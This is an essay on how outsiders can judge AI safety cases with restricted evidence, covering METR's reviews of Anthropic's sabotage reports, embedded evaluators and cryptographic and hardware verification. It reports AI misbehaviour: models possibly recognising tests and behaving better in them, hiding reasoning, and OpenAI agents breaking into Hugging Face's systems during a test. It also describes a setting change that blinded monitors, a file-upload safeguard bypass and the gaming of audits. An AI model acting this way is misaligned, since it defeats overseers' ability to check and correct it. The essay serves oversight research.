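3. *Does the case cover every threat?* She should write her own list of routes to harm before reading the developer's, so that its list doesn't limit her thinking. DeepMind's reviewers had already read its case when they drew up their own list, but they still found routes that need neither stealth nor situational awareness, such as an engineer giving a coding agent too much access.
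4. *Which restricted claims are load-bearing?* She strikes out each one in turn and checks whether the top claim still follows. In DeepMind's argument, the absence of either ability is enough. If the stealth tests were secret, public proof that the model lacked situational awareness would still establish the conclusion. The premise that severe harm requires both abilities has no such backup. In Larch's case, Safeguards and Monitoring are both load-bearing.
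5. *Does anything public contradict a restricted claim?* Accident reports, posted bypasses and the developer's other documents are all worth searching. DeepMind's reviewers compared its case with its safety framework and with the document it published about the model. They also used one of DeepMind's own test results, in which models swayed human decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection. A case that relies on human oversight has to explain that result.

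Asking whether the top claim follows reveals a gap in Larch's public layer that the engineer who checked the outline missed. Safeguards covers the average novice, and Monitoring stops at least nine in ten of the novices who get past the safeguards. That leaves up to one in ten, and no public claim limits the harm they could do. Let U be the yearly harm that Larch would add if its safeguards failed completely, L the limit in the developer's policy, and e the share of novices who get past the safeguards. If those novices are no more dangerous than the rest, the added harm is at most about

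0.1 × e × U.

The developer has published an uplift model with rounded inputs, so a reader can estimate U. If U is six times L, the added harm is at most 0.6L even if every novice gets past, and the top claim holds. If U is fifteen times L, the worst case is 1.5L, and the top claim follows only if e is below two-thirds, so the developer would have to publish a limit on e. The contents of the restricted modules could not close this gap by themselves, because the reader had already granted every claim that those modules support.

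If a case passes these tests, the sceptic can conclude that if Safeguards and Monitoring are true, Larch gives novices no serious help. She can also name the two claims on which she would have to take the developer's word. That is more than she could get from a summary, but the developer cannot present it as proof that Larch is safe.

### When restriction hides a weakness

None of these tests can identify a report that a developer has restricted because the results are bad. Suppose an industry has 100 modules, and in 20 of them the evidence is too weak for the claim. Half of the strong modules and half of the weak ones contain details that would help attackers. If developers restrict only those, 50 modules are restricted and ten of them are weak, so one in five is weak among both the restricted and the published modules. If developers also restrict the other ten weak modules to avoid embarrassment,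 all 20 weak modules are among the 60 restricted ones, making up a third of them. The 40 strong modules that need secrecy then look worse because other developers used restriction to hide weak evidence.

The simplest warning sign in the public layer is a stated reason for withholding that does not fit the withheld material. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, companies that summarise red-team results almost never publish the test protocol or the reasoning behind their risk threshold, though this is their judgement of common practice rather than a count. Parts of a protocol might help an attacker, but it is hard to see how an explanation of why the company chose its threshold would.

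A developer might also quote a flattering figure from a restricted report and call the other figures too sensitive to release. It might publish a kind of result for one model and restrict the same kind for the next, without giving a new reason. Or its competitors might routinely publish what it says no one can publish safely. Each of these may have an innocent explanation. For example, the developer may have learned that its earlier publications helped attackers. But each justifies asking the developer to explain, and it should be able to give a specific answer without revealing the evidence.

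Even generous disclosure sometimes leaves it unclear whether a claim is supported. When Anthropic released its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, the public had a technical report, a risk report and evaluations by two outside bodies. Vishwarupe and colleagues consider this the most cooperative current example of disclosure, yet key sections of the risk report remained redacted.

Their proposal includes a check on such misuse. Authors would list every safety claim, its scope, the evidence needed to judge it and the level of secrecy they want. Ordinary reviewers would check whether that level suits the claim, without seeing the evidence. They would reject a claim that a model is safe to deploy if nobody could inspect the evidence for it, unless the authors had right-scaled the claim. A confidential panel could separately rule that the evidence was not sensitive enough to withhold.

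Right-scaling also makes hiding a weak report less attractive, because the developer avoids embarrassment but loses the claim. However, a developer also loses its claim if its evidence is strong but too dangerous to show even a confidential panel. If restricted evidence never counted, developers would have less reason to pay for thorough red-teaming. Some might publish hazardous details to keep their claims, and others might stop publishing safety cases. DeepMind's reviewers acknowledged that public criticism like theirs could similarly discourage companies from sharing their cases.

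Discounting every withheld module equally therefore treats the 40 sound modules in the example like the 20 weak ones. To tell them apart, someone has to open the modules, or at least a random sample of them.

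## The view that an independent reader must open the module

Someone who opens a restricted module can judge its evidence for herself and compare it with the other modules, as Rowan's consistency reader would. If she is independent and free to report, her findings are evidence too, and the public layer should set them out as carefully as it would a test result.

A mistake that became known in 2025 is a good argument for this view. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) argued that the company's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. One of its main claims was that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. That claim would be weaker if training had penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning, since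 it might then have learned to leave bad intentions out.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first said this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nobody could have found this from the published text, and Anthropic found it only because a reader with access asked.

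### What METR read and where it disagreed

METR started in August 2025 with the unredacted report and a draft review by an internal Anthropic team. It also saw sample data from Anthropic's alignment assessment (its tests for misaligned behaviour) and the evidence behind a ruling that the model was below a threshold for dangerous autonomy. It then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm, such as that nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly on tests.

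METR agreed that the risk was low, but its published review lists 12 issues with the argument and rates three of them significant. An earlier draft of the review listed 23, six of them significant, and Anthropic changed its report to address many of these. The main remaining disagreement was over whether Anthropic's tests could miss it if the model reasoned about misaligned goals by something like instinct, without writing anything down.

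Anthropic wrote a similar report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR finished its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* in March 2026. Its reviewers saw five passages that the public version of Anthropic's report omits and got answers to more than two dozen questions. The six reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* had almost no such contact.

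METR again agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible, though it had two major disagreements. It thought the model might recognise Anthropic's tests as tests and behave better in them, and it knew of minor misbehaviour that those tests had not caught. It also thought Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Five of the 16 had first said this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers when Anthropic followed up.

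Anthropic had published that detail about the survey in another document, so any careful outsider could have used it. On other points, private information changed METR's assessment. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed for 4% of them and that staff had done a basic check of those by hand. With this and other information, METR downgraded one of its issues from significant to minor. Anthropic also admitted that its experiments on secret side tasks had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at such tasks than the report stated. METR then became slightly less worried about these tasks and slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the other experiments.

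### A finding for each module

Larch's public layer mentions its outside reviewers in a single field of RE-1, the entry for the red team's report. To use their findings as evidence, the developer has to make and support claims about the reviewers' reading. It can't place these claims beneath Safeguards, because GSN allows nothing under an away goal, but it can group them with Safeguards under a new public goal.

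- SafeguardsChecked: The Safeguards claim is true, and independent readers have checked its support.
  - Safeguards (restricted module): A novice who wants Larch's help with an attack will, on average, spend more time getting past its safeguards than the help saves him.
  - SafeguardsReading: Two outside readers opened the whole module in August 2026 and found that its evidence supports the claim, with one disagreement outstanding.
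    - Access: The readers saw everything in the module and could ask for more. Evidence: the access terms, and a list of requests that the developer refused
    - Competence: Both readers have run red-team exercises on other models. Evidence: their published work
    - Independence: Neither reader owns shares in the developer or earns more for a favourable finding. Evidence: signed declarations and the payment terms
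    - Freedom to report: The developer could remove attack methods and figures from the readers' statement, but could not change or block its findings. Evidence: the publication terms
    - Result: The readers' statement supports the wording of SafeguardsReading. Evidence: the signed statement

An outsider can dispute any of the five claims under SafeguardsReading without opening the module, for example by finding that one reader used to work for the developer. The wording of SafeguardsReading also separates the readers' opinion from the fact they were judging. Two honest, competent readers can miss a flaw in the module, and then SafeguardsReading is true and Safeguards is false. The diagram can't show how much the readers' word should raise an outsider's confidence.

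The signed statement contains the substance:

| Part of the statement | Entry |
|---|---|
| Module and version | Safeguards, version 3, including the bridging argument |
| What we read | The full report, every transcript of a successful bypass, and a random tenth of the others |
| What we could not check | Whether the testers stopped trying too early |
| Does the evidence support the claim? | Yes |
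| Does the module fit the others? | Yes. We compared the times for replacing a banned account with the records in Monitoring. |
| Disagreement | One of us thinks the developer underestimates how much time the answers save. This is significant but does not change the finding. |
| Removed from this statement | Two figures, neither material to the finding |

The developer could instead announce that "independent experts reviewed Larch's safety case in August 2026". That sentence would be true even if the readers had rejected every module. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that such a statement can create a false sense of security if people take the existence of a review as a sign that the developer's practices are adequate.

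Even an overall verdict leaves out a lot. METR agreed with Anthropic overall about Claude Opus 4.6, but it also gave separate verdicts on each of four key claims and eight routes to catastrophe. It was "uncertain" about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. It only "mostly" agreed about three of the routes, because Anthropic's argument on those relied on the same tests. Verdicts this detailed let a public reader trace a doubt about one part of a case to every claim that depends on it.

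Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that outside evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's stated safety claims and report the results publicly. In a modular case, the claims that modules pass to the public layer already form a list of such claims.

Reviewers also have to state which version their findings cover. METR reviewed the 11 February 2026 version of Anthropic's report and reviewed it again after a revision on 3 March, which removed two significant issues and six minor ones. METR (2026) promised on its page for the two reviews to update its review if later changes to the public report materially affected its opinions.

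### Marked and unmarked omissions

A reader with access can also check whether the developer has been honest about what it left out. In both reviews, METR assessed the general nature and scope of Anthropic's redactions, whether the stated reasons for them were right, whether they struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether any of them mattered to METR's disagreements.

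In the 2025 report, Anthropic marked every redaction where it occurred. METR confirmed this, which gave the public some assurance that nothing was missing elsewhere. METR also judged that the only redacted details that mattered to its assessment were those comparing the new models with earlier ones. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a public description of what those details concerned.

METR checked the five redactions in the 2026 report, which an outsider can't do. A footnote gave the reason for each. Four footnotes cited intellectual property, but METR found that one of those passages contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. The fifth cited public safety, and METR would have added operational security. METR also thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside.

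When a developer doesn't mark its omissions, readers have less reason to trust the text it did publish, because any sentence might have lost a qualification. METR's report on several companies, the *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), has this weakness. However, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR nonpublic information for that report and let METR publish without their approval. The table shows how four reviews combined these protections.

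| Review | What the readers had | Developer's control over publication | How the public learns of omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's report, October 2025 | Unredacted report, checklist answers, one staff interview | Check for confidential material; Anthropic changed nothing | Mark at each place |
| METR on Anthropic's report, March 2026 | Unredacted report, answers to over two dozen questions | Redaction and a general veto | Footnote for each |
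| METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, 2026 | Nonpublic information from four companies | No right of approval | General acknowledgement only |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Six days on site | Power to redact any nonpublic information beyond the agreed description of scope and terms | Discussion of how much the redactions matter |

The first two entries in the last column describe Anthropic's own reports, but an independent reader's report can have gaps too. After METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions in an online comment: details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato added that none affected METR's conclusions or tone. The best place for such a list is the evaluation itself.

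Some evidence was never in the developer's report, so its absence leaves no gap to mark. For the March 2026 review, Anthropic answered many questions in private messages, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave those answers out of the public report. METR labelled two issues as "resolved by private correspondence". Readers can learn from the label that METR had a doubt and dropped it, but not why. In another case, Anthropic added the missing information to its revised report, so METR could delete the issue. This is better whenever the answer is safe to publish.

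### Who controls the reader's report

Sceptics may reply that the reader depends on the company she is judging, which chooses her, gives her access and may hire her again. During the March 2026 review, Anthropic could veto publication entirely. METR was free to say throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never been published. METR also disclosed the one change that resulted from Anthropic's check, a rewording of a minor issue, and said it wanted future checks to cover only redactions.

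Both reviews contain pointed criticism that Anthropic allowed the public to see. However, METR rated none of the issues it raised "critical", its term for a flaw likely to overturn the report's main conclusion. The reviews therefore show that a developer will tolerate serious disagreement about parts of its case, but they don't show what it would do with a veto if the reader rejected the whole case.

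By autumn 2026, control over publication was openly disputed. In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, people familiar with the talks said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve full reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

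Later that month, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

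*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes terms that would make a reader more independent. Evaluators would disclose conflicts of interest, take no payment that depends on their findings, and wait before joining a developer they had assessed. The developer would promise not to sue over work within the agreed scope. Very few people have the necessary skills, though, so a rule against all past ties to developers would exclude most of them. Publishing the ties and the contract terms is more realistic and gives outsiders something to check.

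### Chosen files and short visits

A developer can also mislead an independent reader by choosing what she sees. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's figures on how much more computing had gone into the new model. It had some protection because its checklist included a request for Anthropic to confirm that it had withheld nothing researchers would consider essential. Any such omission would then have made Anthropic's explicit statement false. METR also asked Anthropic to let Anthropic employees read the answers, and got permission to interview staff who hadn't seen them. It conducted only one interview, and found no substantial inconsistency.

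A reader who can test the system has less need to trust the files that describe it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes how one METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic in March 2026, attacking the monitors that watch the company's own AI agents. Changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that the monitors ignored it. METR said the flaw was "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A restricted module could have accurately described the monitors as their designers understood them, and a careful reader would have approved it.

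During an internal test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a final model could have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The reader of a monitoring or security module should therefore be able to try the real controls, and she should specify in her statement whether she did.

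Such work takes time, and readers have had little of it. In 2026 METR sent Anthropic a draft two weeks after the review began. METR received the revised report on 3 March and submitted its updated review the next day, by which time the model had been public for weeks. The investigation at OpenAI was supposed to take two days and took six. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the investigators could not query the model involved, and the incident was so large that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

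The paper recommends a continuous presence, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A reader who stays can build on earlier work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a later review of another Anthropic report, drew on the five redacted passages and the private answers from the reviewers' earlier work. Long familiarity can make a reader less critical, so the paper suggests that colleagues outside the company occasionally check her findings.

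Sampling also helps when time is short. Take the industry with 60 restricted modules, 20 of them weak. If a reader opens five at random, the chance that she picks at least one weak module is

1 − (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) / (60 × 59 × 58 × 57 × 56) ≈ 0.88.

If developers were using secrecy to hide weak evidence, reading five modules would probably reveal it, provided that the reader can recognise a weak module and that nobody else chooses the five. She would learn little about any particular module among the other 55, so a claim the safety case depends on, such as Safeguards, needs its own reading.

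### Doubts that a reader cannot explain

Sometimes the reason for a doubt is secret too. In the Larch example, the developer believes the answers save a novice at most 30 hours, and the safeguards add 40. The dissenting reader thinks the saving is closer to 36. The claim still holds, but with a margin of four hours instead of ten, and she can't publish either figure.

An independent reader can still say which premise she doubts, how serious the doubt is and whether it changes her conclusion. METR did this by grading each issue as minor, significant or critical, and by classifying it as a problem with either the reasoning or the adequacy of the information. The minor issue that METR reworded was about how far Claude Opus 4.6 differed from the previous model in scale and training. In the published version, METR omits the differences but states that good behaviour by the older model is weak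 evidence about the newer one.

If the developer disputes such a doubt, outsiders can't judge who is right. A second reader with the same access could, and the developer could publish her verdict next to the first reader's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that the reader take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board or another oversight body and, if that fails, to a government body that can see a largely unredacted account. METR's public account of its pilot at Anthropic describes no formal procedure of this kind.

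The public case should change as well. If the dissenting reader had put the saving at 45 hours and the other reader had agreed, the developer should have withdrawn the Safeguards claim. It would not have had to explain why, but attackers would have noticed the withdrawal, so it would have had to restrict access to Larch first.

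## The view that evidence can be verified without being shown

An independent reader has limited time, and the developer usually has some say over what she sees and publishes. A program could do part of her job by reading an entire restricted file and outputting a single verdict. Anyone could then confirm which program produced the verdict and from which file.

For some claims, a cryptographic proof would be better than a human reader. Larch's developer needs the red team's average time (40 hours) to exceed the time that the answers save (30 hours). Both figures are secret, so the outside reviewers can only give their word that the first is larger. A cryptographic proof could show everyone that one sealed number is larger than another without revealing either, though it would not show that the red team had measured the right thing.

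### Sealing a file with a hash

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a digest. The same file always gives the same digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one. To commit to a report, the developer

1. picks a long random number ρ
2. computes c = H(ρ, report), where H is the hash function, and publishes c
3. later gives ρ and the report to an authorised reader, who recomputes c.

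*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) names the two properties a commitment needs. It is *hiding* if c reveals nothing about the report, and *binding* if the developer cannot later pass off a different report as the original. The random number keeps short secrets hidden. If the developer hashed "40 hours" without it, an attacker could hash every whole number of hours up to 1,000 and see which one matched.

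A digest in RE-1, the public entry for the red team's report, would let the two outside reviewers confirm that they had read the same version and would keep the developer from later replacing the report unnoticed.

Anthropic (2026) uses commitments like this on its dashboard for software vulnerabilities that its models find. The ledger held 7,349 digests on 2 November 2026. Anthropic at first shows only an entry's digest and date, adds the severity once it has told the software's maintainers, and names the project when the disclosure period ends. Withdrawn entries stay on the list. The dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the digest. An outsider who needs proof of the date has to save her own copy or rely on someone else's ledger.

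### Hardware that reports which program it ran

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of a computer with encrypted memory, designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter what runs inside. It can also prove to a distant reader which program it ran, a process called attestation:

1. As the program loads, the hardware computes a digest of its code, called a measurement.
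2. The program processes the private data and puts a digest of its result into a report.
3. The hardware adds the measurement and signs the report with a key tied to the chip.
4. The reader checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates, and compares the measurement with that of the program she expected.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, ran three AI benchmarks inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The auditor loads encrypted tests, the developer loads an encrypted model, and only a total score comes out. With a small Llama model, 100,000 tokens (word fragments) cost $5.80 in the TEE, $2.61 on an ordinary processor and $0.12 on a graphics chip. The TEE was about 48 times as expensive as the graphics chip. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 is the ratio of the ordinary processor's price to the graphics chip's. Schnabl and colleagues expect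 the overhead to fall to about five times with graphics chips that support TEEs.

### Proving a statement and nothing more

With a zero-knowledge proof, the reader doesn't have to trust a chip maker. The prover shows that a relation R(x, w) holds between a public statement x and a private witness w. For Larch's comparison, x is a pair of commitments and w is the two numbers with their random values. R holds if the numbers match the commitments and the first number is larger. A true statement always passes, a prover without a valid witness almost certainly fails, and the reader learns nothing about w except that it satisfies the relation.

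Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain how a large computation can be verified without being shown. The prover writes the computation as a set of equations and commits to the intermediate values. The reader's software then sends random challenges that a cheating prover could not have prepared for. One common method checks a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds, so a sum of a billion terms needs about 30 rounds.

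An auditor could use such a proof to check a model that it is not allowed to see. In an example from *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), a financial institution proves that its secret credit-risk model computed a score from approved data. The auditor receives digests of the model and the data, but not the model itself.

Checking a proof takes little computation, but producing one for a large model takes a lot. *zkLLMPoT* (October 2026) reported about 131 seconds to prove most of the work of scoring a 13-billion-parameter model on 512 tokens, plus the time to commit to the model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) took 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip to cover 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model, 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. But Sable is not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 such proofs would leak a secret model's weights. Solberg also describes FlashProve,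 an Anthropic system that hides the weights and works on a 400-billion-parameter model. By default, each FlashProve proof checks a single token.

These results make *Beyond Training* (2026) partly out of date. In September it rated such proofs "Requires R&D" and found that none of the four vendors it studied offered them. But Sable and FlashProve both replace the model with a version that uses only whole-number arithmetic. Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model agrees with the original on the most likely token in 86.3% of positions. A developer that wants credit for a proof about this version has to offer the same version to its users.

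### The Attestable Audit protocol

When a program is secret, the reader of an attestation can't work out the right measurement, so she has to accept the one the developer gives her. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) solves this problem with two public programs that run in TEEs. A builder turns the secret source code into a finished program, and an auditor tests the same code.

The protocol has five parties. The relying party decides whether to use the system, and a verifier checks the evidence for her. The developer owns the secret code, and the attester is the machine that runs the finished program. The chip maker vouches for the hardware. Imamura assumes that the developer may cheat with forged, outdated or mismatched certificates, and that the verifier follows the rules but would like to learn the secrets.

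| | Builder | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Private inputs | Source code; build settings | Source code; build settings; auxiliary material, such as formal proofs |
| Public input | None | Audit configuration, such as rules and time limits |
| Contents of the certificate | Digests of the code and build settings; measurement of the finished program | Digests of the code, build settings and auxiliary material; audit configuration; verdicts |

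A signed hardware report accompanies each certificate. The developer sends both certificates to the verifier, who does the following:

1. She obtains the measurement m of the program that the attester is running.
2. She computes the builder's measurement from its public release. She then checks that the builder's report has this measurement, a valid signature and the digest of the build certificate.
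3. She makes the same checks on the auditor's report.
4. She confirms that both certificates contain the same digests of the code and build settings, and that m matches the measurement in the build certificate.

The build certificate links m to h, the digest of the code, and the audit certificate links h to the verdict, so the running program came from code that received that verdict. The last step also catches a developer who presents a favourable audit of different code.

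The source code, build settings, auxiliary material and finished program stay hidden. The verifier sees their digests or measurements, the audit configuration and the verdicts. She has to trust the chip and its maker's certificates, and she relies on the tools inside the builder and auditor. A compiler with a hidden back door could make a dangerous program from harmless code, so those tools must be open to inspection.

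The protocol's security analysis excludes physical attacks, but Imamura takes them seriously. In an attack called TEE.fail, researchers extracted signing keys from current hardware with equipment costing less than $1,000. A developer that hosts the auditor on its own machines could use such a key to forge certificates, so Imamura recommends a neutral host such as a cloud company. If the chip maker withdraws its approval of a compromised version, the developer has to rerun the audit on repaired hardware.

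Imamura's prototype checks a Python script for syntax errors and scans it for security flaws, then issues a signed report. It doesn't implement the verifier's side. Imamura reports no measured times or prices, but expects the overhead to be a constant multiple of the ordinary running time. Imamura considers zero-knowledge proofs impractical for work as heavy as building software or auditing code with an AI model.

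### What the certificates add to RE-1

Imamura also sketches a version for secret model weights. It needs no builder, and the verdict can be a benchmark score. The server that runs the model is open source and attests to the digest of the weights it loads.

Larch's developer could use this version to replay the red team's recorded attempts against the deployed safeguards. The audit passes if no attempt that failed in the original test now succeeds. Since the audit configuration is public, the harmful requests and bypass methods have to go into the auxiliary material. The audited files have to include the filters as well as the weights.

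| Output | Field in RE-1 | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Digest of the auxiliary material | Version | Fixes which requests and transcripts the audit used |
| Audit configuration | Kind of evidence | Lets outsiders read the grading rule |
| Digest of the weights and filters | What would invalidate it | Changes when the developer changes either one |
| Verdict | Assumptions | Supports the assumption that the safeguards in service are as strong as those in the test |
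| Signed report from the auditor | Who has read it | Adds a public program to the human readers |
| Attestation from the running server | Assumptions | Ties the audited files to the service that people use |
| Chip maker's list of withdrawn approvals | Expiry | Can end the certificate's validity early |

None of these outputs could give the reason for restriction or show whether the safety case depends on the claim. The replay also could not show that the red team found the quickest method, since the auditor only tries the methods in its files.

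Certificates can themselves leak information. If Larch's developer published a new digest each time it retrained the filters, anyone could use the dates to work out the retraining interval, which the developer had removed from its public layer. Kotevska, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence*, ask anyone who makes a privacy claim to state the protected asset, the observer, the channel, the permitted disclosure, the guarantee and the evidence. RE-1 has no field for permitted disclosure, and it needs one if it includes certificates.

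### A valid proof of the wrong thing

Each of these tools can show that a stated check gave a stated result on a stated file. The meaning of the result depends on the check. A program that verifies a formal proof can establish a theorem, given the proof's assumptions. Fuzzing, which runs software on many unusual inputs, establishes only that those inputs caused no failure. Imamura leaves it to the relying party to decide how much to rely on each result.

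Luck and colleagues show that a valid proof of a model's accuracy can mislead. In their attack, the developer learns the audit data before committing to a model, then constructs training data so that a model honestly trained on it does well on the audit data and badly elsewhere. One such model scored over 99% in the audit and under 30% on fresh examples of the same kind. The proof of accuracy was valid, and the commitment ensured that the developer deployed the model that had passed. Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable.

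Their remedy is for the developer to commit to the model before the auditor tests it on data that is independent of both the model and its training data. Nobody should reuse a test set once the developer has learned much of it. For Larch, outsiders should therefore write new harmful requests after the developer has fixed the weights and filters. Replaying the old transcripts can reveal that the safeguards have weakened, but the developer could have trained its filters on those transcripts.

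### Twenty audits and one certificate

Imamura concedes that a developer may run many audits and disclose only the favourable ones. A certificate records the result of one audit under one configuration, so it doesn't show that no audit ever failed.

Suppose a flawed system passes an audit with probability 0.1. If the developer runs 20 independent audits, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

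The developer can then publish a genuine certificate and delete the failures. Suppose also that a sound system passes each audit with probability 0.9, and that a reader starts with even odds on whether the system is sound. After a single audit that the developer had to publish, a pass raises her confidence to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.90.

If the developer may choose the best of 20, a sound system almost always has a pass to show, but a flawed one has a pass 88% of the time. Her confidence should rise only to

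1 / (1 + 0.88) ≈ 0.53.

The certificate looks identical in both cases. To interpret it, she needs to know how many audits there were.

The figure of 0.88 holds only if the audits are independent. Running the same scanner 20 times on the same code would give the same answer each time. But many tests of AI models involve chance, and a developer can also change the prompts, the grader or the model slightly between attempts. Imamura advises relying parties to specify which audit configurations they require. That stops the developer from choosing an easy test, but the developer could still repeat the required test or submit 20 versions of the model.

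### Registering audits in advance

A public register makes unreported audits visible. Before each audit, the developer would publish the digests of the model and the test material, the audit configuration, the number of runs and the rule for passing. It would add the result afterwards, so an abandoned audit would leave an entry with no result.

Imamura describes an existing type of ledger, a code transparency service, that could publish and timestamp audit claims. It issues a receipt for each new entry and doesn't allow anyone to alter old ones. The public auditor program could refuse to start without a receipt. A developer that expected a bad result and switched off the machine would then leave an unexplained gap.

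*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for claims about AI research agents. The people running the audit set an error budget in advance, and every audit they start uses up part of it, even if they never finish. Suppose Larch's reader will accept a total chance of 0.1 that a flawed system gets a pass. If the developer registers 20 audits, each one must be strict enough that a flawed system passes with probability 0.005 at most. The total is then no more than

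20 × 0.005 = 0.1,

whether or not the audits are independent. The developer pays for its extra attempts, since a sound system is also more likely to fail a stricter audit.

Registration can't stop a developer from rehearsing, because the auditor program has to be public. The developer can run it privately as often as it likes and register only once it expects to pass. Writing new tests after registration, which Luck and colleagues recommend for a different reason, makes those rehearsals much less useful.

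Honest developers will also need to change their plans. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), a registered audit of prediction models, logged 147 amendments and halted four defective runs, so a rule that voided every amended audit would have voided it. The register should instead keep the original plan and show whether each change came before or after anyone saw the results.

### Withheld support and withheld defeaters

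In some systems, a person who withholds evidence hurts only herself. Suppose a laboratory door opens for anyone who has a key card and a permit from either the manager or the safety officer. Someone who hides her permit stays outside. Gallo (2026), in *Beyond Proof of Possession*, builds rules for computer access in this form, from positive conditions joined by "and" and "or". With such a rule, extra evidence can turn a refusal into an acceptance but never the reverse. If a smaller set of evidence is enough, so is any larger set that contains it:

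if E ⊆ E′ and E is accepted, then E′ is accepted.

A safety argument doesn't work this way, because its readers also have to consider defeaters. In simplified form, the rule is

accept = support ∧ ¬defeater.

Suppose one of Larch's testers got dangerous answers within three hours by hiding her questions in an uploaded file. If the developer withholds this transcript, its case looks stronger than it is, whereas withholding transcripts of failed attempts weakens the case. The Safeguards claim can therefore be false even if every certificate the developer has published is genuine.

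A register partly solves this because the reader can require a result for every registered audit, with no more failures than the plan allows, instead of only checking that she has seen no failed audit. A missing result then blocks acceptance. The red team could likewise number each of its sessions in the ledger before the session begins. The developer would then have to account for the session with the uploaded file.

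Gallo also explains when a negative condition is safe. A system can reliably check that two facts differ if it has already verified both, but not if the answer depends on outside records it may not have, such as an organisation chart. Similarly, an attested program could read every transcript in a sealed file and confirm that none contains a bypass quicker than 30 hours, but it could not confirm that the company knew of no other bypass. An engineer might have described one in a private message, or a customer might have reported one to the help desk. Checking only the files Anthropic had chosen would not have raised METR's question about training pressure.

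## How much confidence survives a withheld module

Two readers of Larch's public layer can agree that the top claim follows from the claims beneath it and still disagree about whether to believe it. One may give the Safeguards and Monitoring claims nearly as much credit as the developer does, while the other gives them none. Putting numbers on their doubts shows how far apart they are and what would bring them closer. The figures for Larch are illustrative judgements that a reasonable person might make, not measurements.

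### Adding up the doubts

Someone's doubt in a claim is the probability she gives to its being false. Larch's top claim follows if Coverage, Safeguards, Monitoring and Response are all true and the inference from them is sound. It can therefore be false only if at least one of these five things fails. The chance that at least one of several things fails is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so, writing d for doubt,

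d(top) ≤ d(Coverage) + d(Safeguards) + d(Monitoring) + d(Response) + d(inference).

| | Developer | Cautious reader | Reader who gives the hidden claims no credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Safeguards (restricted) | 0.02 | 0.20 | Up to 1 |
| Monitoring (restricted) | 0.03 | 0.20 | Up to 1 |
| Response | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Inference | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Doubt in the top claim, at most | 0.10 | 0.45 | 1 |

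The 0.02 for the inference is based on the assumption that the developer has limited the harm from novices whom the monitor misses. The public layer initially did not show whether the developer had done this.

The two restricted modules account for the whole difference between 0.10 and 0.45. The reader in the last column does not estimate how likely the hidden claims are, so she must allow for the worst case, which gives an uninformative bound of 1. She can still say that if both claims are true, and if assuming so does not change her other doubts, her doubt in the top claim is at most 0.05.

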